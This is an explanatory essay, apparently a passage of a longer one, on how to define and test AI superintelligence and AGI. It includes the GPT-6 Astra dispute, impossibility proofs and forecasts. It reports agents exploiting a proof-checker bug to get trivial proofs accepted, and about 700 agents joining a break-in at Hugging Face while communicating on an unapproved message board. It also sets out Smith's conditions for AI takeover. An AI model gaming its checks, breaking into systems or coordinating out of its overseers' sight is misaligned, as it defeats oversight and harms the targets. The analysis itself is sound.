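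Genewein and colleagues still find the measure useful. It treats intelligence as a continuous quantity, unlike a pass-or-fail Turing test, and gives no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. It also provides an upper limit in AIXI, which learns from data as efficiently as any agent can on average, so an ASI can approach it but not surpass it. Computable approximations to AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, though the simplest need rapidly growing amounts for modest gains. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine.

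The measure can't show where the bar for ASI lies. Two agents with the same score may be good at quite different things, so even if we knew a system's score, we couldn't tell whether it beats people in virtually all domains.

### Two hundred million hours

At the low end, DeepMind's bar is the work of 10,000 experts over ten years, or about 200 million hours at 2,000 hours a year each. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, had reached at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026 and has recently doubled about every four months. Going from 16 hours to 200 million takes 23.6 doublings, or a little under eight years at that pace, so the trend would reach the bar around the start of 2034. With 50,000 experts, it would take only nine months longer.

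This calculation is not a forecast, because the two quantities are different. A time horizon is the length of a task that one skilled person could do. A working life is about 80,000 hours, and the trend would pass that after 12.3 doublings, or about four years. Beyond that point, METR would have nobody to time, since no one works on anything for 100,000 years. Almost half of the extrapolation therefore covers task lengths that can't be measured by timing people.

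A field's experts do their 200 million hours of work in parallel. If they could divide it into 200,000 projects of 1,000 hours each, a machine with a 1,000-hour horizon could attempt all of them at once. The trend would reach that horizon in two years, so the bar might be met well before 2034. However, researchers rarely know in advance which projects they will need, because many projects fail and early results change what is worth trying next. METR's tasks don't test the ability to choose projects and combine their results, which is a large part of what a field does.

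The success rates differ too, since an ASI has to outperform the experts reliably, not just half the time. The sum could therefore be wrong in either direction. Genewein and colleagues consider large groups of AI systems one of four possible routes to ASI, but treat it as an open question how much more capable a group becomes as it grows. (They also list obstacles that could slow down or stop each route.)

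### Can anyone test for it?

Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition would be completely impractical as a benchmark, because testing a system against it would take years and involve huge numbers of people. They add that we might fail to recognise an ASI if we gave it only ordinary tasks.

Once a system is better than people, they can't check its answers one by one, so testers have to rely on automatic marking. A capable system may find mistakes in the marking program. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Judged only by the number of accepted proofs, the results would have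 looked like a mathematical breakthrough.

Two other proposals are more specific than DeepMind's. One still compares machines with experts, and the other leaves people out.

### A statistical margin over expert groups

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, ranks systems from AAI-0, simple automation, to AAI-5, superintelligence. (The name refers to a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.) To reach AAI-5, a machine must outperform groups of experts in every family of tasks, under the same conditions and by a statistical margin:

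margin = (machine's average quality − experts' average quality) ÷ standard error

standard error = standard deviation of the task-by-task differences ÷ √(number of tasks)

The machine passes a family if its margin reaches a threshold announced in advance. Chojecki suggests 2, a common standard for a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Here are three invented families, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

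| Family | Tasks | Machine | Experts | Standard deviation | Standard error | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | 25 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 3.0 | Pass |
| Chip design | 16 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.080 | 1.25 | Fail |
| Planning experiments | 100 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 2.5 | Pass |

The machine passes two of the three families, for 67 percent coverage. Chojecki requires at least 95 percent. He also requires a pass in every family, which he acknowledges makes the 95 percent threshold redundant.

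In this example, the machine fails in chip design, even though its lead there is by far its largest. Its results vary so much from task to task that 16 tasks are too few to rule out luck. If the testers used 64 tasks and found the same averages and variation, the margin would rise to 2.5 and the machine would pass without having improved.

The margin therefore shows how certain the lead is, not how large. With 10,000 tax returns and a standard deviation of 0.05, a lead of 0.001 would be enough to pass. That is a reasonable test of whether a machine is better than the experts, but not of whether it is much better. Testers could fix this by also requiring a minimum lead.

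Chojecki doesn't specify how many experts are in a group or how long they work. Three experts with one afternoon would be much easier to beat than the research field DeepMind imagines, so whether a machine counts as superintelligent could depend on the group's size and working time.

AAI-5 also has five conditions besides the margin. In simplified form, they are:

- The machine's self-improvement must not slow down in at least 80 percent of the families, and must not slow down much in the rest.
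- It must score at least 0.9 for coordinating several agents, for giving accurate probabilities and, if it controls a robot, for acting reliably and safely.
- It must score at least 0.9 for the amount of good work it does per dollar.
- It must regularly adopt new tools and revise itself, with gains that disappear when testers switch the changes off.
- Its overall score must be two fixed steps above the score at which it qualified as an AGI.

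Some of these conditions don't measure how capable the machine is now. A system that beat every group of experts but no longer revised itself would fail the fourth condition, yet it would be odd to deny that it was superintelligent. The condition might still help to identify a system that is about to become more capable.

Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic data, so there are no measured results to compare with the other tests. He also proves that, under certain assumptions, a system at level AAI-3 will reach AAI-5 in a finite time. But the proof assumes much of what it is supposed to show, because one of those assumptions is that the system's margin over the experts keeps growing in every family until it reaches the threshold.

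### Zenil's test of abstraction and prediction

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues designed a test called SuperARC that compares a machine with an ideal predictor. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents SuperARC as an alternative to tests that rely on assumptions about human intelligence. *Nature Communications* later published the method and results. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil defined a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable, a standard he accepts no human could meet.

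The idea behind the test is that understanding data means finding a short description of it. A program can reproduce the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 by storing all five numbers, or by squaring 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second method stays short however long the sequence gets, and it predicts that the next number is 36. A truly random sequence has no short description, so even an ideal system can't predict it. Zenil sees the history of science as this kind of compression, because astronomers replaced long records of planetary positions with a compact model.

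SuperARC tests whether a system can abstract models from data, solve inverse problems (working back from a result to what produced it), and predict and generate short sequences. Zenil's team tested leading language models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and found that newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil thinks companies are tuning their models for tests designed around human intelligence.

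That explanation is plausible, but other evidence counts against it. Nautilus also describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, solved a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős using ChatGPT, which supplied the main idea. If models score worse on SuperARC while getting better at original mathematics, the test may measure something that this kind of mathematics doesn't much depend on. Zenil replies that recent systems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to software that reasons step by step with symbols. This would help explain the success, but a customer who needs a proof has little reason to care which part of the system found it. The team had also already announced its results in April 2025, so some of the models it tested are probably long out of date.

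Genewein and colleagues mention SuperARC as a promising approach. A computer can generate new problems at any chosen level of complexity, so scores can stay informative after machines overtake people. But no general method can find the shortest description of a sequence, so testers can know a good answer to a problem they generated, but not always the best one.

SuperARC also covers much less than Bostrom's definition does. Predicting sequences well may be important in science, but a system that did it perfectly might be unable to negotiate a contract or run a shop.

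| | DeepMind's bar | Chojecki's AAI-5 | SuperARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Expert groups of no fixed size | An ideal predictor |
| Required result | Better work in a tenth of the time | A statistically clear lead, plus five other conditions | Flawless performance |
| Range of tasks | Virtually all domains | Every family in a chosen set | Abstraction and prediction |
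| Results | None | Synthetic examples | Newer models worse than older ones |

### Does catastrophe require superiority at everything?

A system could fail all three of these tests and still be dangerous. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (Noahpinion) that people worry too much about when AI will surpass humans at everything. Modern AI combines roughly human-level language and pattern recognition with the speed and memory of computers. It can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in many subjects at once, which no person can do. Smith concludes that AI is already superintelligent, even though people still do some things better.

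He points out that human abilities are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart, but humans took control of the planet anyway. In the same way, an AI might take control without being better than people at everything. Smith bets that today's AI could do this if it had three things:

- permanent autonomy and long-term memory
- highly capable robots
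- automation of the whole process of producing AI

He concedes that he might be wrong about today's systems, but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years. He suggests that people who don't want to hand over control consider restricting at least one of the three.

Under Bostrom's definition, Smith's headline is wrong. The best system on the Remote Labor Index failed 141 of 240 freelance projects, so it can hardly be far better than people in virtually all domains. But Smith's argument about danger doesn't depend on whether AI counts as superintelligent. He suspects that people may already be close to the limit of what is possible in judgement and taste. If they are, AI might never be much better than people at recommending a film, or meet DeepMind's bar in those areas. Waiting for a system to meet that bar would therefore be a poor way to decide when to worry.

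The three conditions are the weaker part of the argument. Automating the whole production of AI would presumably include making chips, building data centres and supplying them with power without human workers. A system that could do this would need far broader abilities than anything tested so far. Smith's claim about today's AI therefore assumes much of the progress that is in doubt.

Intelligence also differs from power. If intelligence meant achieving one's goals in many domains, the heads of the most powerful governments would be the most intelligent people alive, which few people believe. They are powerful largely because millions of people accept their authority and cooperate with them. A machine that outdid every physicist would not automatically get that cooperation, just as physicists don't. The Legg-Hutter measure partly avoids this confusion because it starts every agent from the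 same position in each environment and averages its score over very many environments. A president's success, by contrast, depends heavily on holding an unusual position in one environment.

This distinction makes it less likely that a single brilliant AI could seize control by outthinking everyone, but it is less reassuring about large groups of AIs. Companies run mostly by AI could gain influence with customers' willing cooperation, by offering better products at lower prices. Copies of an AI can also share what they have learned far more easily than people can, which could help them coordinate.

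AI agents can do some kinds of harm without being given any authority. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported the following month that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had used an unapproved message board to communicate. The attack shows that a test for dangerous AI should measure particular abilities, such as breaking into computers and coordinating without permission, long before any system can outperform a whole research field. These agents were far below DeepMind's bar, though the attack was not a catastrophe.

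## Arguments that machines cannot get there, and the replies

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Most critics doubted a claim about one model. Some researchers go further and argue that no machine could ever learn to think like a person, or that today's methods will stall before any machine does.

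### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether his claim was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

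Huang offered no definition. He had claimed in March that AGI existed, after the podcaster Lex Fridman defined it as an AI that could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang added that the company didn't have to stay that valuable. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A machine could therefore be an AGI by the March definition and still be unable to do what Nvidia does.

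The critics included Gary Marcus, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales and Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports Marcus's objections, and Information Age interviewed Walsh and Johnson. Some of their objections are about what Astra can do and others about what "AGI" means.

| Critic | Objection | Concerns |
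|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Huang declared AGI without defining it | Definition |
| Marcus | Astra has improved in areas such as programming, but nobody has shown that it is capable across the board | Evidence |
| Walsh | An eight-year-old can surely do trivial things that Astra can't | Evidence |
| Walsh | ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence | Evidence |
| Johnson | "Economically valuable work", in OpenAI's charter, depends on a value judgement | Definition |
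| Johnson | "Smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, tasks or tools | Definition |

New tests could answer the objections about evidence. Walsh's first objection would be especially easy to check by giving an eight-year-old and Astra the same few hundred small tasks. How much the result matters depends on the definition. Failing a single task that the child can do would disqualify Astra under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires every ability of a well-educated adult, but not under OpenAI's, which requires Astra to do only "most" valuable work.

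Johnson doesn't believe Astra is an AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. No test result can answer that objection. Forrester, which had published a definition in August 2025, thirteen months before Astra, judged that Astra is an AGI. It found that Astra had only just reached the first of the definition's four stages, which requires a system to learn, collaborate and build tools within one field under close supervision. Collaboration was Astra's weakest point.

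Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves it hasn't, because a real AGI would end the argument. This doesn't follow, because people who use different definitions will go on disagreeing however capable the machine becomes.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another objection to the evidence, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. The objection seems too strong for ARC-AGI-3, because Astra's memory features gave it no hints about the games.

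Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, since Nvidia sells the chips. That incentive, like OpenAI's charter, is a reason to want independent tests. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

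Marcus doesn't think AGI is impossible. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argues that language models probably won't deliver the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could.

### A proof that machines can't learn to be human

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that building a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow impossibly fast as situations become more complex. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. Their claim is that nobody could find it by learning from examples.

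They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

- She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors.
- She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- Her program has a maximum size, and a suitable program of that size is guaranteed to exist.
- She doesn't have to succeed every time, and her program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

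The last condition is very lenient. If people might do any of 5 things in a situation, out of 100 possible ones, a program that picks at random looks human 5 percent of the time. Ingenia's has to do only a little better. In symbols, the program A must satisfy:

probability that A's behaviour is human-like ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

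The proof works by contradiction:

1. It starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program answers every question correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. Nobody has a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.
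3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could feed it the puzzle's examples as if they were situations and behaviours.
4. They could test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the process several times and keep the best program. If it beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly. If no fast method for the puzzle exists, Ingenia can't have one either.

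Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but goes wrong in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the third step. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on any examples that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of functions that cryptographers designed to have no pattern anyone can find. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. Human chess moves, for instance, have some pattern because they follow the rules of chess.

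He shows that the same proof would rule out things machines already do. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced by "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, yet programs learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder problem than Ingenia, since their data are messy. Guerzhoy replies that the idealised problem is easier in some ways but may be harder in others, because patternless data can be harder to learn from than human data. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines *can* learn to be human. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour exactly in mathematical terms, then show that an important part of it is unlearnable.

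Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Children learn to behave like people from far fewer examples than Ingenia has, presumably because evolution gave them brains suited to the task. Machine learning also depends on such built-in tendencies, called inductive biases. For example, the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a structure suited to natural images. The proof doesn't address whether engineers can find equally good biases for general intelligence, which is an open question.

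A repaired proof would still not rule out superintelligence, because it concerns only human-like behaviour. AlphaZero, for example, beat the best chess programs without learning how people play.

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about arbitrary data, so no experiment can refute it, but they also make a practical prediction that learned systems won't match human behaviour even slightly better than chance in complex situations. Language models are evidence against this prediction, because they predict the next word of a long human text far more often than chance would. Van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. That is sometimes true, but as a general rule it would let them dismiss any success.

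The prediction that astronomical amounts of computation are needed may also need revising. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture which implies that the time needed to solve many NP-hard problems grows exponentially with their size. If one of the refutations holds up, "NP-hard" would be a less reliable sign of how much computation a problem requires, though such problems might still be impractical to solve.

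### Can mathematics describe a mind?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who develops AI software, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue for impossibility in a different way. In outline:

1. To equal human intelligence, engineers would have to emulate the system that produces it, the brain and nervous system.
2. This is a complex system. It exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and the way its parts interact keeps changing.
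3. No mathematical model can capture such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models, so they will never equal human intelligence.

The usual reply is that brains are physical systems and already do the work, so intelligence doesn't require anything beyond physics. Landgrebe and Smith can agree that brains are physical and still deny that a computer could do the same, but they should then explain which useful abilities of the brain a computer must lack.

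The argument's first step is the easiest to reject, because a machine can do a task without imitating the system that people use for it. AlphaZero did this in chess, and Claude ported Bun to a new language without anyone first writing down equations for an engineer's brain.

The third step is more plausible, but it may not matter. Forecasters can't predict the weather on a particular day next year, partly because tiny measurement errors grow, but a simulation can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a machine accountant would only have to keep good accounts, not predict what a particular human accountant will think next.

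*There Is No General AI* (2019), an earlier paper by Landgrebe and Smith, argues that computers can't pass the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the machine was GPT-4.5, they picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. This result counts against the claim, though five minutes is short. A machine that passed for a colleague over several months of messages would be much stronger evidence, but no such result seems to have appeared.

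### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, expect machines to surpass people but think AGI is the wrong goal. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is one of the four authors. They argue that human intelligence isn't general. They say evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, and people mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots.

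Chess is the main example. People consider Magnus Carlsen brilliant at it because they compare him with other people, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily. Some animals also do things that people can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this if it could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure this by how fast the system learns. They reject the Legg-Hutter definition as infeasible, because no system with limited resources could do well in every computable environment. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent, because it treats human abilities as general.

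Demis Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis thinks the brain is general because, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer), it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

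Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about what "general" means, and both can be right. Suppose a panel of 20 switches controls a light. The switches have about a million settings, each of which either turns the light on or doesn't, so the number of possible rules for the light is 2 multiplied by itself about a million times, a number with more than 315,000 digits. A person could learn "the light is on when switch 3 is up", but almost all the other rules are patternless lists of a million entries that nobody could memorise. LeCun is right that people can learn hardly any of the rules, but Hassabis can reply that they can learn most of the ones worth knowing.

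Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised machines will beat general ones. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. This argument has a similar weakness to van Rooij and colleagues' proof, because most possible problems are as patternless as most rules for the light. But useful problems have a lot in common, so practice on one can help with another. Their better argument is that resources are limited, so a system that spends all its capacity on protein folding should be better at it than one that also has to do other tasks.

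A general model that beat the best specialised program in its own field would count against this view. In *Slay the Spire*, programs trained only on that game still do much better than general models, but in mathematics the general models have caught up. Google DeepMind's specialised programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold. The general models probably used far more computing in training, so the comparison doesn't show which approach makes better use of limited resources.

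The new definition is also less practical than it looks. Testers would still have to choose which of the many human tasks to check, and Goldfeder and colleagues concede that they haven't defined which tasks count as useful.

### Learning, reliability and data

Many critics think machines could match people but doubt that today's methods will be enough. One common objection is that models stop learning once people start using them, except by storing notes. Forrester says that Astra learned new games well but that "the learning dies with the run". Huxiu similarly observes that Astra invents notation for one task and then discards it.

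An agent that became clearly better at a real job over six months, and kept the improvement, would count against this objection. No such agent has appeared, but the October results on *Earthborne Rangers* showed that leading models could improve over a few playthroughs by keeping notes. Genewein and colleagues think stored notes, proofs and software tools could help AI systems improve much as culture helped people. An accountant also relies on knowledge held elsewhere in her firm.

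LeCun argues, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat, that language models become less reliable as their answers get longer. The models write one token at a time, and each token may introduce an error, so a longer answer is less likely to be entirely correct, just as longer code is less likely to be free of bugs. With an error rate of 0.1 percent per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being correct. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one.

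The Bun port refutes that assumption. It was a long task, and Claude's first draft didn't compile, but Claude fixed the errors and the port came out right. The argument is stronger where nothing reveals a mistake, as with a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks.

Reliability is still a serious limit. Huxiu writes that the length of task AI can handle falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent. The 12-hour figure matches METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so these numbers probably don't describe Astra. Three months earlier, METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could handle only 27-minute tasks at 80 percent. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that reliable performance is improving too.

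The third objection is that machines need too much data. A child may hear 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The objection would fail if a model matched a twelve-year-old after training on only as much language as a child hears, but none has done so. Once trained, though, a model may need little experience of a new task. In ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Whether Astra's training makes this comparison unfair depends on whether evolution counts as part of a human's training.

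Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that neural networks need explicit, symbolic models of the world. In a passage that gleem quotes, he finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds such models. If he is right, Astra is evidence both that language models had a real gap and that developers can close it. He also doubts that making models bigger will keep making them better. Astra can't settle that question, because OpenAI changed its methods as well as using its largest training run yet, and outsiders can't tell which of the two led to the improvement.

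### The obstacles DeepMind lists

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles between AGI and superintelligence, some of which could also delay AGI. They leave open whether each would stop progress or only slow it. The tests and verdicts below are not theirs.

| Obstacle | What would count against it | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Steady progress using data that machines generate | Partly |
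| Costs grow faster than returns | AI income that pays for ever larger systems | Not yet clear |
| Neural networks aren't enough | An undisputed AGI built mainly from them | No |
| Research gets harder | Faster progress for the same effort | Not yet clear |
| Machines can't form new concepts | A model that discovers a major concept missing from its training data | No clear case |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability | A broad test that works above human level and resists cheating | No |
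| Society slows AI down | Continued progress despite accidents and opposition | Partly |

A shortage of data is probably less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Models that repeatedly train on their own raw output can get worse, but developers can have a model spend longer on each answer and then train it on the best results, much as AlphaZero learned from its own searches. Simulated tasks already play a large part in training. This kind of training works best where software can check the answers.

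Genewein and colleagues also doubt that the growing difficulty of research will slow progress much at first. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within weeks. They estimate that better chips, more investment and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing available for AI by about ten each year. At that rate, running 18 times as many copies in about fifteen months would cost the same as running the original number today. But the AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

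Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, doubts that models can form new concepts. He argues that they learn from ideas people have already extracted from the world, such as force or causality, and can only recombine them. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would arrive at general relativity. AI has since proved new theorems, but a new theorem doesn't necessarily need a new concept. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that even if Lerchner is right about single systems, a large group of them might still outperform human organisations.

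Deliberate slowdowns have already happened. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The company later released GPT-6.2 Astra, so this was only a delay.

### How forecasters split

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

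This implies less than an even chance by 2050. If the system has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. The word "every" also makes the date later, because a machine that excels in 297 of 300 qualifying occupations isn't yet an AGI.

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. The scenario defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It describes one possible course of events, and some of its authors expected slower progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that AI time horizons double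 every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, a horizon of 16 hours in the spring of 2026 would grow to 2,000 hours, a working year, in the second half of 2028.

Forecasts often disagree because they use different definitions, but that can't explain this gap. The scenario sets a stricter standard than the survey and still has machines meeting it about twenty years sooner.

Much of the disagreement is probably about recursive self-improvement, which drives the fast progress in *AI 2027*. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible but expect it to slow down eventually, because experiments take time and chips have to be manufactured. The institute ran its survey in April and May, before Astra came out, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But the date *AI 2027* gives for superhuman programmers is now only months away, and in August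 2026 Anthropic still found human attention to be the bottleneck in its own work.
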